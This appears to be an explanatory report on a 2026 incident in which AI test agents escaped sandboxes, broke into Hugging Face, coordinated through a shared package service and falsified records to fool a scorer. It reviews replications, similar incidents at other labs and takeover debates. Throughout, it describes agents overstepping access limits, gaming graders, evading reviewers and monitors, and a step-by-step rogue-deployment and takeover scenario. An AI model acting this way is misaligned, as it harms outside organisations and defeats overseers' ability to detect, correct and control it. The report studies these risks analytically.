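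Even this assumes that agents behave the same in a group as alone. Bouke warns that sharing discoveries could change how often agents try something forbidden and how often they give up. He suggests running groups with and without a shared channel, giving both the same total number of attempts, and comparing how often agents break the rules.

Many current tests also don't record enough about individual agents. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations and found that 87 of them recorded agents breaking a rule or acting outside their permitted scope, but only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate result. 79 of the evaluations counted an agent that ran out of budget as having failed. A researcher couldn't tell from those results whether the agent had been about to give up or would have kept looking for a way around the rules.

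ExploitGym was meant to test single agents. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could break into Hugging Face, submit the right flag and get the same score as one that followed the rules. The signs of trouble were in the package service, where the agents were writing to one another.

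## Was it a product of unusual test conditions?

There is a good case that the July attack could only have happened in a test. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, switched off its classifiers, and left out the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that come with its products. Most of the agents involved ran on a prototype trained for persistence. Many had tasks that nobody had solved, and every agent could reach the same package service. Without that service, the agents would have lost both their message board and their main route to the internet.

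OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, which is a version of the argument that unusual test conditions produced it. Some of the agents had far larger reasoning budgets than customers get, which gives that argument some support. According to Bouke's reading of OpenAI's chart, participation in the message board was almost zero at the three lowest of seven reasoning settings and rose to about 7% at the highest.

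### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The company compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the production version of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the production setup could cut the rate of these attacks more than 100-fold.

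OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the July agents. The second model flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

These experiments are the best evidence for the outlier argument, but OpenAI has published very little about them. It gives no absolute rates or number of runs, and says only that the rate "can drop" this much. In one place it credits the drop to ChatGPT's production setup instead of Codex's. It changed the prompt and the surrounding software together, so we can't tell which change mattered. It also doesn't say whether the agents had a message board, or whether they behaved better only because they gave up sooner.

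A 100-fold drop in the attack rate might not be enough for a test this large. If 2% of 30,000 agents would otherwise attack an outside company (both figures are invented), the production setup would cut the number of attackers from 600 to six. Even six could be enough to cause an incident, since in July one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and hundreds of others benefited.

### Unusual for customers, normal inside a lab

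OpenAI says it often does research without production safeguards, and it describes the tests themselves as routine. The conditions were therefore fairly normal inside the company, though they would be unusual for a customer.

In threat models such as rogue deployment, much of the risk is there too, because a developer's strongest models run on its own computers before anyone else can use them.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a blind spot in AI policy in her Fortune commentary, *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026). She notes that the White House had begun to require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. These tests do not address models that companies already use internally. She adds that no existing policy would have required OpenAI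 or Hugging Face to tell the public or the government about the attack.

Toner thought the research model was awaiting clearance for release. OpenAI later said it had never intended to release the model. This strengthens her argument, because a rule tied to release dates would never have covered the model that did most of the damage.

Her first proposal is to run the existing pre-release tests on a company's best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. But the July agents escaped during a similar test, so more testing could increase the danger unless companies also contain the tests better. Her longer-term ideas avoid that problem. They include mandatory incident reports and resident examiners, like the regulators who work inside major banks.

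### Can researchers reproduce it?

Researchers can find out which conditions matter by rebuilding the situation and removing one of them. The largest attempt so far is ROGUE-AI, a November 2026 project at Texas A&M University described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. For each incident, the project's AI agents identify the cause given in a public report and build two offline versions of the situation that differ only in that cause. The project then runs current models in both versions and uses ordinary code to check whether any harm occurred.

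Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18 to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. In the main runs, they reproduced the harm in 57 of the study's 108 reconstructions. The study's overall figure of 89% is less impressive than it sounds because it includes another 39 reconstructions where the harm was reproduced by older or weaker models, or after the researchers had changed the reconstruction, for example by giving the agents more turns.

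#### The message board

For the Hugging Face incident, the researchers put 70 agents in separate containers. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than those involved in July. Half of them couldn't finish their task because the decryption key they needed had gone to another agent. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board.

All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 of them posted a request for the key, the first after 62 seconds. In the control, the line that had listed the board listed a read-only service instead, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

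In another run, the researchers told agents not to message one another, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key messaged others anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the first one lacked, so the result doesn't show that the rule backfired.

So agents will turn to an unassigned channel for help even when they aren't taking a hacking test and aren't prototypes trained for persistence. But this step was easier than the one the July agents took, because the researchers supplied a message board, whereas the July agents had to invent theirs. The experiments also didn't reproduce the July agents' cooperation. None of the 233 agents that held keys ever opened the board, so nobody answered the requests.

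ROGUE-AI couldn't reproduce the escape from the sandbox because the escape depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems. The paper reports that another group, Gensee, has reproduced part of it with a live agent. ROGUE-AI also failed to reproduce three other incidents in which agents got out of test environments. In those reconstructions, nothing about the task gave the agents a reason to leave.

#### The attack itself

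Anthropic has tested the later steps in a simplified simulation. It gave models a hacking task that they couldn't complete honestly, and told them that using an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. The only way to get the flag was to break into a simulated package service and then a simulated Hugging Face. A message board contained notes from other agents explaining how to do it.

None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. So an impossible task and a ready-made route were not enough on their own to cause an attack, at least for these models. The result fits OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded cheating.

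These tests call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own products, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that doesn't. The agents also had only written notes from others, rather than hundreds of other agents working alongside them.

ROGUE-AI seems to show instead that the situation matters more than the model. Differences between its reconstructions explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. But all five of its models were ordinary released products, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that models differ much more when one of them has learned to cheat in training.

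ROGUE-AI also tested OpenAI's production software on ten reconstructions of incidents in which agents had deleted or exposed data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 3 of 30 runs inside Codex, with approval prompts turned off, and in 3 of 30 in the researchers' own simpler setup. All the harm came from one reconstruction, in which the agent deleted the originals without noticing that the files it had copied were empty placeholders. Telling an agent to stay within bounds can't help much if it doesn't see the danger. But many of the July agents knew they were out of scope, so OpenAI's production prompt may well have more effect on behaviour like theirs.

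### Has it happened elsewhere?

Agents from several companies have reached real systems without permission. The evidence varies a lot in quality.

| Incident | Who established it | Safeguards | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests at the UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | The institute, from its own systems | Classifiers off | Unclear when agents knew their targets were real |
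| Four incidents with Claude models | Anthropic | Cyber safeguards off | No independent findings yet |
| Gemini's access to three organisations, May 2026 | Google, in statements to the press | Unclear | No public technical report |
| Edits to a German wiki, May and June 2026 | Independent researchers | Unclear | Few details about the agents' tasks |
| Access to an Australian government portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, with a government investigation under way | Unclear | Dispute over whether it was a hack |

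#### The UK AI Security Institute

The British case is the hardest to dismiss. Most of the misbehaviour came from another company's model, and the institute (AISI) doesn't sell models, so it had no new tools to promote. That matters because some commentators suspected the recent incidents were a stunt to show off developers' new tools, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

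The agents already had internet access, but according to Pinsent Masons, AISI hadn't told them what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent think it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

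The agents also cooperated to some extent. One left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it after a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner Irregular, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's main public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations in the first three incidents hadn't noticed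 anything until Anthropic contacted them.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in an exercise. By September, it had changed its mind. It replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

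Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added a notice that access wasn't permitted, it mostly stopped.

Anthropic also tested its production safeguards on three incidents, and its cyber classifiers would have blocked all of them. A reviewer similar to OpenAI's would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's in the third incident. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a slight variation of the same action. Another monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. OpenAI's claim about its own reviewer is therefore plausible, but flagging an agent's past actions doesn't show that the reviewer would have stopped the agent.

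The evidence for what the models did is strong, and Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, but it later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR is now investigating under an agreement that runs for at least eight weeks, compared with the six days it had at OpenAI.

#### Google and later cases

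Much less is known about Google's case. Raftari (2026) gives a careful account in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, based on statements Google made to reporters in September. During a test by Irregular in May, Gemini got into protected systems at three organisations. It guessed a password in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two. Google says the model believed the websites were part of its test and stopped each time. Stopping is a good sign, but Gemini did so only after it had got in. Raftari treats Google's explanation as provisional because the company has released no technical report.

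All four Anthropic incidents, the Gemini case and another involving Meta's Muse Spark came from tests by Irregular, so they don't amount to six separate failures of isolation. They do show that models from three companies will attack real targets in a badly isolated test.

More cases involving OpenAI's agents came out in September. 80,000 Hours reports that independent researchers found agents had made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, using it to share answers and ways out of their sandboxes. OpenAI then confirmed that agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before the Hugging Face incident, though it described their tasks as benign.

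The most disputed case is in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI detected the access on 11 August, and it became public on 24 September. The Australian government opened an investigation, and some headlines said that the agent had hacked a healthcare database. On 25 September, the news site The Record reported growing doubts about whether the agent had hacked the portal. Bouke, who cites that report, says only that the agent reached a government statistics portal.

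In ROGUE-AI's reconstruction, models used a sign-in already saved in the browser to enter a restricted part of a simulated portal in 14 of 15 runs, compared with none of the 30 control runs. This makes unauthorised access plausible, but the researchers didn't have OpenAI's logs, so they can't confirm what its agent did or settle whether unusual test conditions explain it. The case is reasonable evidence that an agent entered an area it shouldn't have, but weak evidence that it broke in.

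### What remains without these conditions?

Bouke's dataset of 22 incidents suggests that the conditions of the July incident were common in others. In 19 of the 22, agents had an open route out of an environment meant to be isolated. Six involved tasks that couldn't be completed within the rules. The true number may be higher, because nine reports lack this information.

The dataset includes only incidents with a first-hand report, and most come from tests, so we can't use it to estimate how rare such behaviour is in ordinary use. We can't use Bouke's 102 safety evaluations either, because none was published with all the data needed to estimate how an agent's risk of overstepping builds up over repeated attempts.

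ROGUE-AI also accepted victims' accounts and news stories as evidence, and found 72 incidents in which agents had caused harm in real use. In 62 of these, nobody was attacking the agent. But most were accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong database. ROGUE-AI attributed only 17 of the 72 to an agent overreaching in pursuit of its goal or breaking an explicit instruction, which is closer to what happened in July.

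What happens when each condition is missing?

The incident happened during a hacking test, but agents have also crossed boundaries during ordinary work. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. On 26 May, other agents doing unrelated research used strangers' Hugging Face credentials to build a relay to the internet. Anthropic also tested its models on general coding and data tasks that they couldn't finish without leaving a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70% of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

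Training clearly makes a difference, but the behaviour wasn't a quirk of one unusually persistent prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol took a small part in the July attack, and Mythos 5 misbehaved at AISI. The agents that took over OpenAI's own systems on 19 July ran on another unreleased model with different later-stage training.

**Broken tasks** seem to matter most as a trigger. In the ROGUE-AI experiment, only agents that couldn't finish their task used the message board. But AISI's agents show that a solvable task doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

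Without the shared package service, the July agents would have found it much harder to get out and work together. But the wiki and GitHub cases show that agents with internet access can find other places to communicate. In all seven of Bouke's incidents involving several agents, the agents communicated through a channel nobody had meant to provide.

**Missing safeguards.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments suggest that production safeguards would have prevented most of this behaviour. That is reassuring about the models customers use, but much less so about research inside labs, where companies often run their models without those safeguards.

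Some conditions also matter more in combination. Bouke describes a study by Ying and colleagues that varied whether an agent had lost sight of its limits and whether it had an opportunity to do harm. When both were true, agents caused unauthorised effects in 55% of runs, compared with at most 10% under any other combination.

The test conditions therefore explain the scale of the July attack fairly well. Nobody has reported another attack in which hundreds of agents worked together to break into a company, and this one probably required thousands of hopeless tasks, a shared service and a model trained to keep going. But the conditions don't fully explain why the agents exceeded their limits. Agents from more than one company have done this when it helped them finish a task, sometimes during ordinary work and sometimes when they could have finished the task within those limits.

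## How close did this come to an AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, AI systems end up in charge and people can no longer stop them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*, says that anyone who tried would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Nothing like that happened in July. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and ending their runs stopped them. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in late August that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

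### Cotra's argument

Cotra's essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, begins with what she got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, or that one agent started several helpers. She thought the reports of agents "leaving notes" might be a garbled description of the summaries agents write for themselves when they run short of memory. She also expected that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers.

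Instead she found about 1,200 agents writing to one another and working together on large projects to fool a scorer. She was also surprised that agents gave up their own runs for the group and worked so hard to falsify their records.

She compares this with the reward hacking that was publicly known about six months earlier. Typically, a single agent edited a test so that its program would pass, or opened a file of answers it wasn't supposed to see. Her scale runs from that behaviour to a takeover, and she places the July incident past the middle. The 50% is a position on this scale, not a probability, so someone could agree with it and still think a takeover unlikely.

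In her account, the takeover would start inside an AI company:

1. Agents set up a hidden rogue deployment on the company's computers.
2. They tamper with the systems that staff would use to find and remove them.
3. They recruit the new models that the company trains, or alter the training data so that new models side with them.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI systems, until the agents control the company and the development of future AI.
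5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which lets the agents seize power.

Cotra gives a date only for the first step, which she expects leading agents to be capable of within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she adds that it may already be possible, and that a dramatic improvement in companies' security could delay it. She is forecasting what agents will be able to do and doesn't predict a takeover by that date.

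### Was July such a big jump?

Many more agents worked together in July than in the earlier public cases, and they went much further in tampering with records.

However, part of the difference in scale arose because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and connected them to one service. Fifty agents with the same tendencies would have caused a much smaller incident.

The baseline for the comparison has also changed, because the German wiki and RubyGems cases happened before July but came to light only after Cotra's essay. If the behaviour had been growing for months, the July incident was a smaller jump than it seemed in August, and there is less reason to expect another jump of the same size soon. The late discoveries are not reassuring, though, because they show how long such behaviour can go unreported.

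### Would agents want a rogue deployment?

Cotra's argument holds even if agents don't dislike people or want power for its own sake. In the interview, she points out that each July agent could do only a limited amount of work before its run ended, and that the agents thought about this constantly. If they could have launched new agents with no such limit and no monitoring, they could have had those agents work on ways to cheat. Cotra thinks that if any agent had found an easy way to do this, it would probably have posted it on the message board and others would have used it.

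This is plausible because the agents had already collected access without knowing what they would use it for and, according to Cotra, dozens to hundreds of them worked on each big project.

But a deployment set up to pass a test has no purpose once the test is over. Cotra answers that its aims could change, because the new agents would take their instructions from other agents, and a group that came to care about its own survival would outlast one that didn't. That could happen, but there is little evidence of it from July. Some agents drifted from their own tasks to the group's, but METR reported none with a goal beyond the end of the tests.

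Agents would also have to hide from people. The July agents hardly tried, which Cotra calls one of the most comforting aspects of the incident, though she thinks this comfort is fragile. The same models can give advice about a user's relationships, so they understand people fairly well. They focused on an automated scorer because they had read a paper that described one. METR has people read transcripts to check for cheating, and Cotra thinks the agents would probably have tried to fool those people if they had read about them instead. She imagines the agents watching the company's internal chat to find out whether staff had noticed anything.

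However, the agents that took over an OpenAI cluster on 19 July ran on a newer model and were even less discreet. Cotra says they were "really loud" right after they gained administrator access, which is how OpenAI's security team noticed them.

### Could they set one up?

By some accounts, the July agents already came close. In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, quotes Hugging Face's description of a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 of its machines. The agents had set their programs there to restart, so deleting them one by one would not have been enough. No one has reported that these programs included a copy of the model, or that the model ran anywhere outside OpenAI.

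Patel's greater concern is what happened inside OpenAI. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes him as writing that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments there after 12 July, or having copied their own weights. He doubts that they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That isn't a strong reason, since a hidden deployment might not cause visible trouble for a long time. OpenAI's clean-up is better evidence. The company removed the accounts and programs that agents had left behind and reported no unmonitored copies of a model, although nobody outside OpenAI has checked.

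#### METR's October review

METR had begun to study the risk of rogue deployments before the incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of that risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, METR published a judgement on Anthropic's models as they stood in July.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways Anthropic hadn't detected. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out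 misalignment".

This counts against the claim that the whole industry was on the brink of a takeover in July. It also supports Cotra's view that a lack of capability prevented one, and capability is the factor that changes fastest. However, the review covers a different company from the one whose agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR describes it as "relatively lightweight" because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

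METR had much more access for a second review, which covered AI systems doing AI research and so is relevant to the later steps in Cotra's account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

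#### The December hacking result

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. According to its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, never succeeded.

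GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate below about 78% under those conditions would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The conditions were favourable to the model, whose cyber safeguards the institute had switched off. A setup error also gave it a head start, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, progress had surprised the institute, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story carried by Geo News.

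This result makes it hard to argue that agents will fail to set up a rogue deployment because they can't break into well-secured systems. The test provides almost no evidence about whether they could stay hidden, since no defenders were watching and the models had no need to avoid detection. It also provides no evidence about what the models would do without being told to attack.

### Could a foothold grow into a takeover?

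Cotra imagines a hidden group of 100 to 10,000 agents using a small share of a company's chips. Since AI companies train new models every few weeks, the group could keep trying to recruit a more capable member. Meanwhile, the company would be handing its research to AI systems as fast as it could.

The events of 19 July partly support the recruiting step. Agents on a newer model found what earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to become administrators. But they were also taking a hacking test, so the stolen keys were useful for their own task. A new model doing ordinary work might ignore such an invitation or report it, although the July agents' silence about the attack is a reason to doubt that it would make a report.

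The group would also have to go unnoticed for months in a company that needs all the chips it can get. OpenAI missed agents in its own systems for most of a week, and then overlooked one version of the research model for several days while shutting down the rest, though it found them once it was looking.

How long the agents would have to stay hidden depends on how fast AI research speeds up, which Cotra is very unsure about. She accepts that a slower pace would give people more chances to notice, but thinks a well-hidden group might wait. Her last two steps have the least evidence because they rely on companies and governments giving AI systems far more responsibility than the July agents had.

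### Other readings of the incident

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called the incident a textbook case of misalignment soon after OpenAI's announcement in July. He compared it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the world into paperclips. Critics had argued that language models wouldn't behave like this because they learn by imitating human text and don't have goals. Alexander replied that companies now also train models to succeed at long tasks, and that this gives them goals based on success.

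Alexander doesn't think the agents were about to take over. He cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Alexander puts the July incident in the first group and asks how long it will be before an AI has both the ability and the motive to go rogue.

In Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander says that the economist Tyler Cowen took the mild outcome as a sign that the danger isn't so bad. Alexander compares this to deciding that a cancer is harmless because the first symptom is a slight cough. The analogy is imperfect, because doctors know from many patients how cancer develops, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover. But Alexander is right that limited damage from agents with no reason to destroy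 anything is weak evidence about what agents with such a reason would do.

Some people who worry about misalignment also urged caution. Buck Shlegeris, whose account of rogue deployments resembles Cotra's argument, warned against claiming that the incident proves current alignment methods don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, though Alexander points out that this was a guess. METR later found no sign that OpenAI had trained the research model simply to comply with any request, but it didn't investigate the training.

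80,000 Hours worries that loss of control could cause a catastrophe within one to ten years, but much of its argument about this incident doesn't depend on a takeover. The organization asks what would have happened if a similar group had attacked a bank, a hospital or a government agency with weaker security than Hugging Face.

#### A lesson about security?

Others thought talk of rogue AI was a distraction. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson was how self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools after Hugging Face could not use leading American models in its response. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for $100 million to help its community build defences, and Alexander similarly notes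 that the company benefits when open models look good.

The commercial motives don't make the advice wrong. Better isolation and fewer exposed credentials would probably have prevented the July attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Good security would also make Cotra's first step harder, but it would help less with the rest of her account, in which the agents already work inside the company and staff willingly give them access.

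The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is an existential threat. In an essay from April 2025, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". Applied to the July attack, their view suggests treating it as an industrial accident and improving the safety engineering, which is much of what OpenAI did afterwards. The comparison with electricity is weaker in one respect, because the agents looked for ways around the barriers. OpenAI repaired the package service after 5 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way out.

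### Does "50% of the way" mean anything?

Cotra measures progress by what agents have already done, but a sceptic who accepts Hammond's distinction can reply that the remaining steps are the hard ones.

Suppose that a takeover requires five steps and agents have completed three. By that count, they are 60% of the way. But the chance of a takeover is 1% if each of the last two steps has a 10% chance of succeeding, and 81% if each has a 90% chance. (All these numbers are invented.) The count is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to judge how worried to be.

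The disagreement is therefore about how hard the missing steps are.

| Missing step | Why it may be hard | Why it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting independence | The agents needed OpenAI to keep running their model | Later agents became administrators inside OpenAI, and newer models are better at hacking |
| A goal beyond the score | METR reported no agent that had one | Some agents already put the group's projects ahead of their own tests |
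| Resistance to correction | Agents would have to anticipate what people will do and outlast a determined response | The July agents never seem to have recognised a shutdown, so nobody knows how they would have reacted |

Cotra's best reply is that the missing steps require different motives more than new skills. Agents that could rewrite their target programs and get them into the package service's storage could probably also have avoided drawing attention and watched for signs that staff had noticed them. This argument is persuasive for short-term hiding, but less so for surviving months of searching by people who know something is wrong, which no agent is known to have done.

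Nobody knows how quickly a model's motives could change in the direction she fears. That depends on training, the part of the incident outsiders know least about. Her claim that the July incident went further than any earlier public case is well supported, but no agreed scale exists for checking the 50% figure.

Her forecast about rogue deployments is easier to test. A company could give agents an isolated copy of its research network and tell them to set up a hidden deployment while its security staff try to find it. This would test whether the agents can do it, but not whether they would try without being told.

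### Christiano's warning

In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. His lecture covered the Hugging Face attack, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). He said the previous three to six months had looked much like what he would expect in the run-up to a disaster.

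In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano spoke for himself and not for OpenAI. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers don't slow down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that he thinks a takeover is more than 30% likely once superintelligence exists.

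Christiano's numbers are probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with Cotra's 50%. They also depend on capabilities increasing much faster than anything seen in July. The incident is relevant to his numbers because of the agents' motive. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, as the July agents did.

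He also describes how an AI might resist a government, which Cotra leaves vague. In Gibbs's *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), he suggests that the AI could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between people. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. The July agents did none of this.

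Christiano's warning shows that an expert in the field takes the near-term danger seriously. It isn't new evidence about what the July agents wanted or could do, and it shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Cotra's argument, since Christiano and Cotra were both partly reacting to the same incident.

### Was it a warning shot?

A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger while the harm is still small enough for people to act in time. Cotra told Patel that the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents were capable enough to do something alarming but made almost no effort to hide it from people. They also attacked an outside company, which had its own reasons to investigate and tell the public. Agents that quietly took over part of an AI company might leave nothing for outsiders to find.

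The blog Digital Spirits asks why this incident got so much attention when earlier ones didn't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The blog suggests that July's incidents stood out partly because the AI companies themselves stressed that they mattered. But July was also a clearer warning about loss of control, whereas the two earlier cases were warnings about misuse because people were directing the AI.

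Politicians responded quickly. By early August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general had demanded that the company preserve its records. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that cited the incident and would ban superintelligence. In July, two representatives had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their models quickly, but Alexander thought it might be too soon to call this a result of the attack.

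Attention to the incident was also uneven. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered "not really" when asked whether the Hugging Face attack had come up during his visit to Congress, according to *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. 80,000 Hours' timeline of the response, which runs to mid-September, lists letters, investigations and bills but no new law. More than 100 companies signed a call for joint defence against AI-driven attacks, but it included no binding commitments.

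The main argument inside the industry was about slowing AI development. A week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to Alexander, an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon seemed shaken by the incident but doubted that a company could achieve much by slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, replied that specific plans for a coordinated slowdown already existed. Alexander agrees with both and estimates that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and Altman agreed.

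Two months later, Christiano still thought companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now" (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). The incident persuaded many people in the industry that they need a way to slow down, but doing so while competitors are still racing is much harder than agreeing that it's needed.
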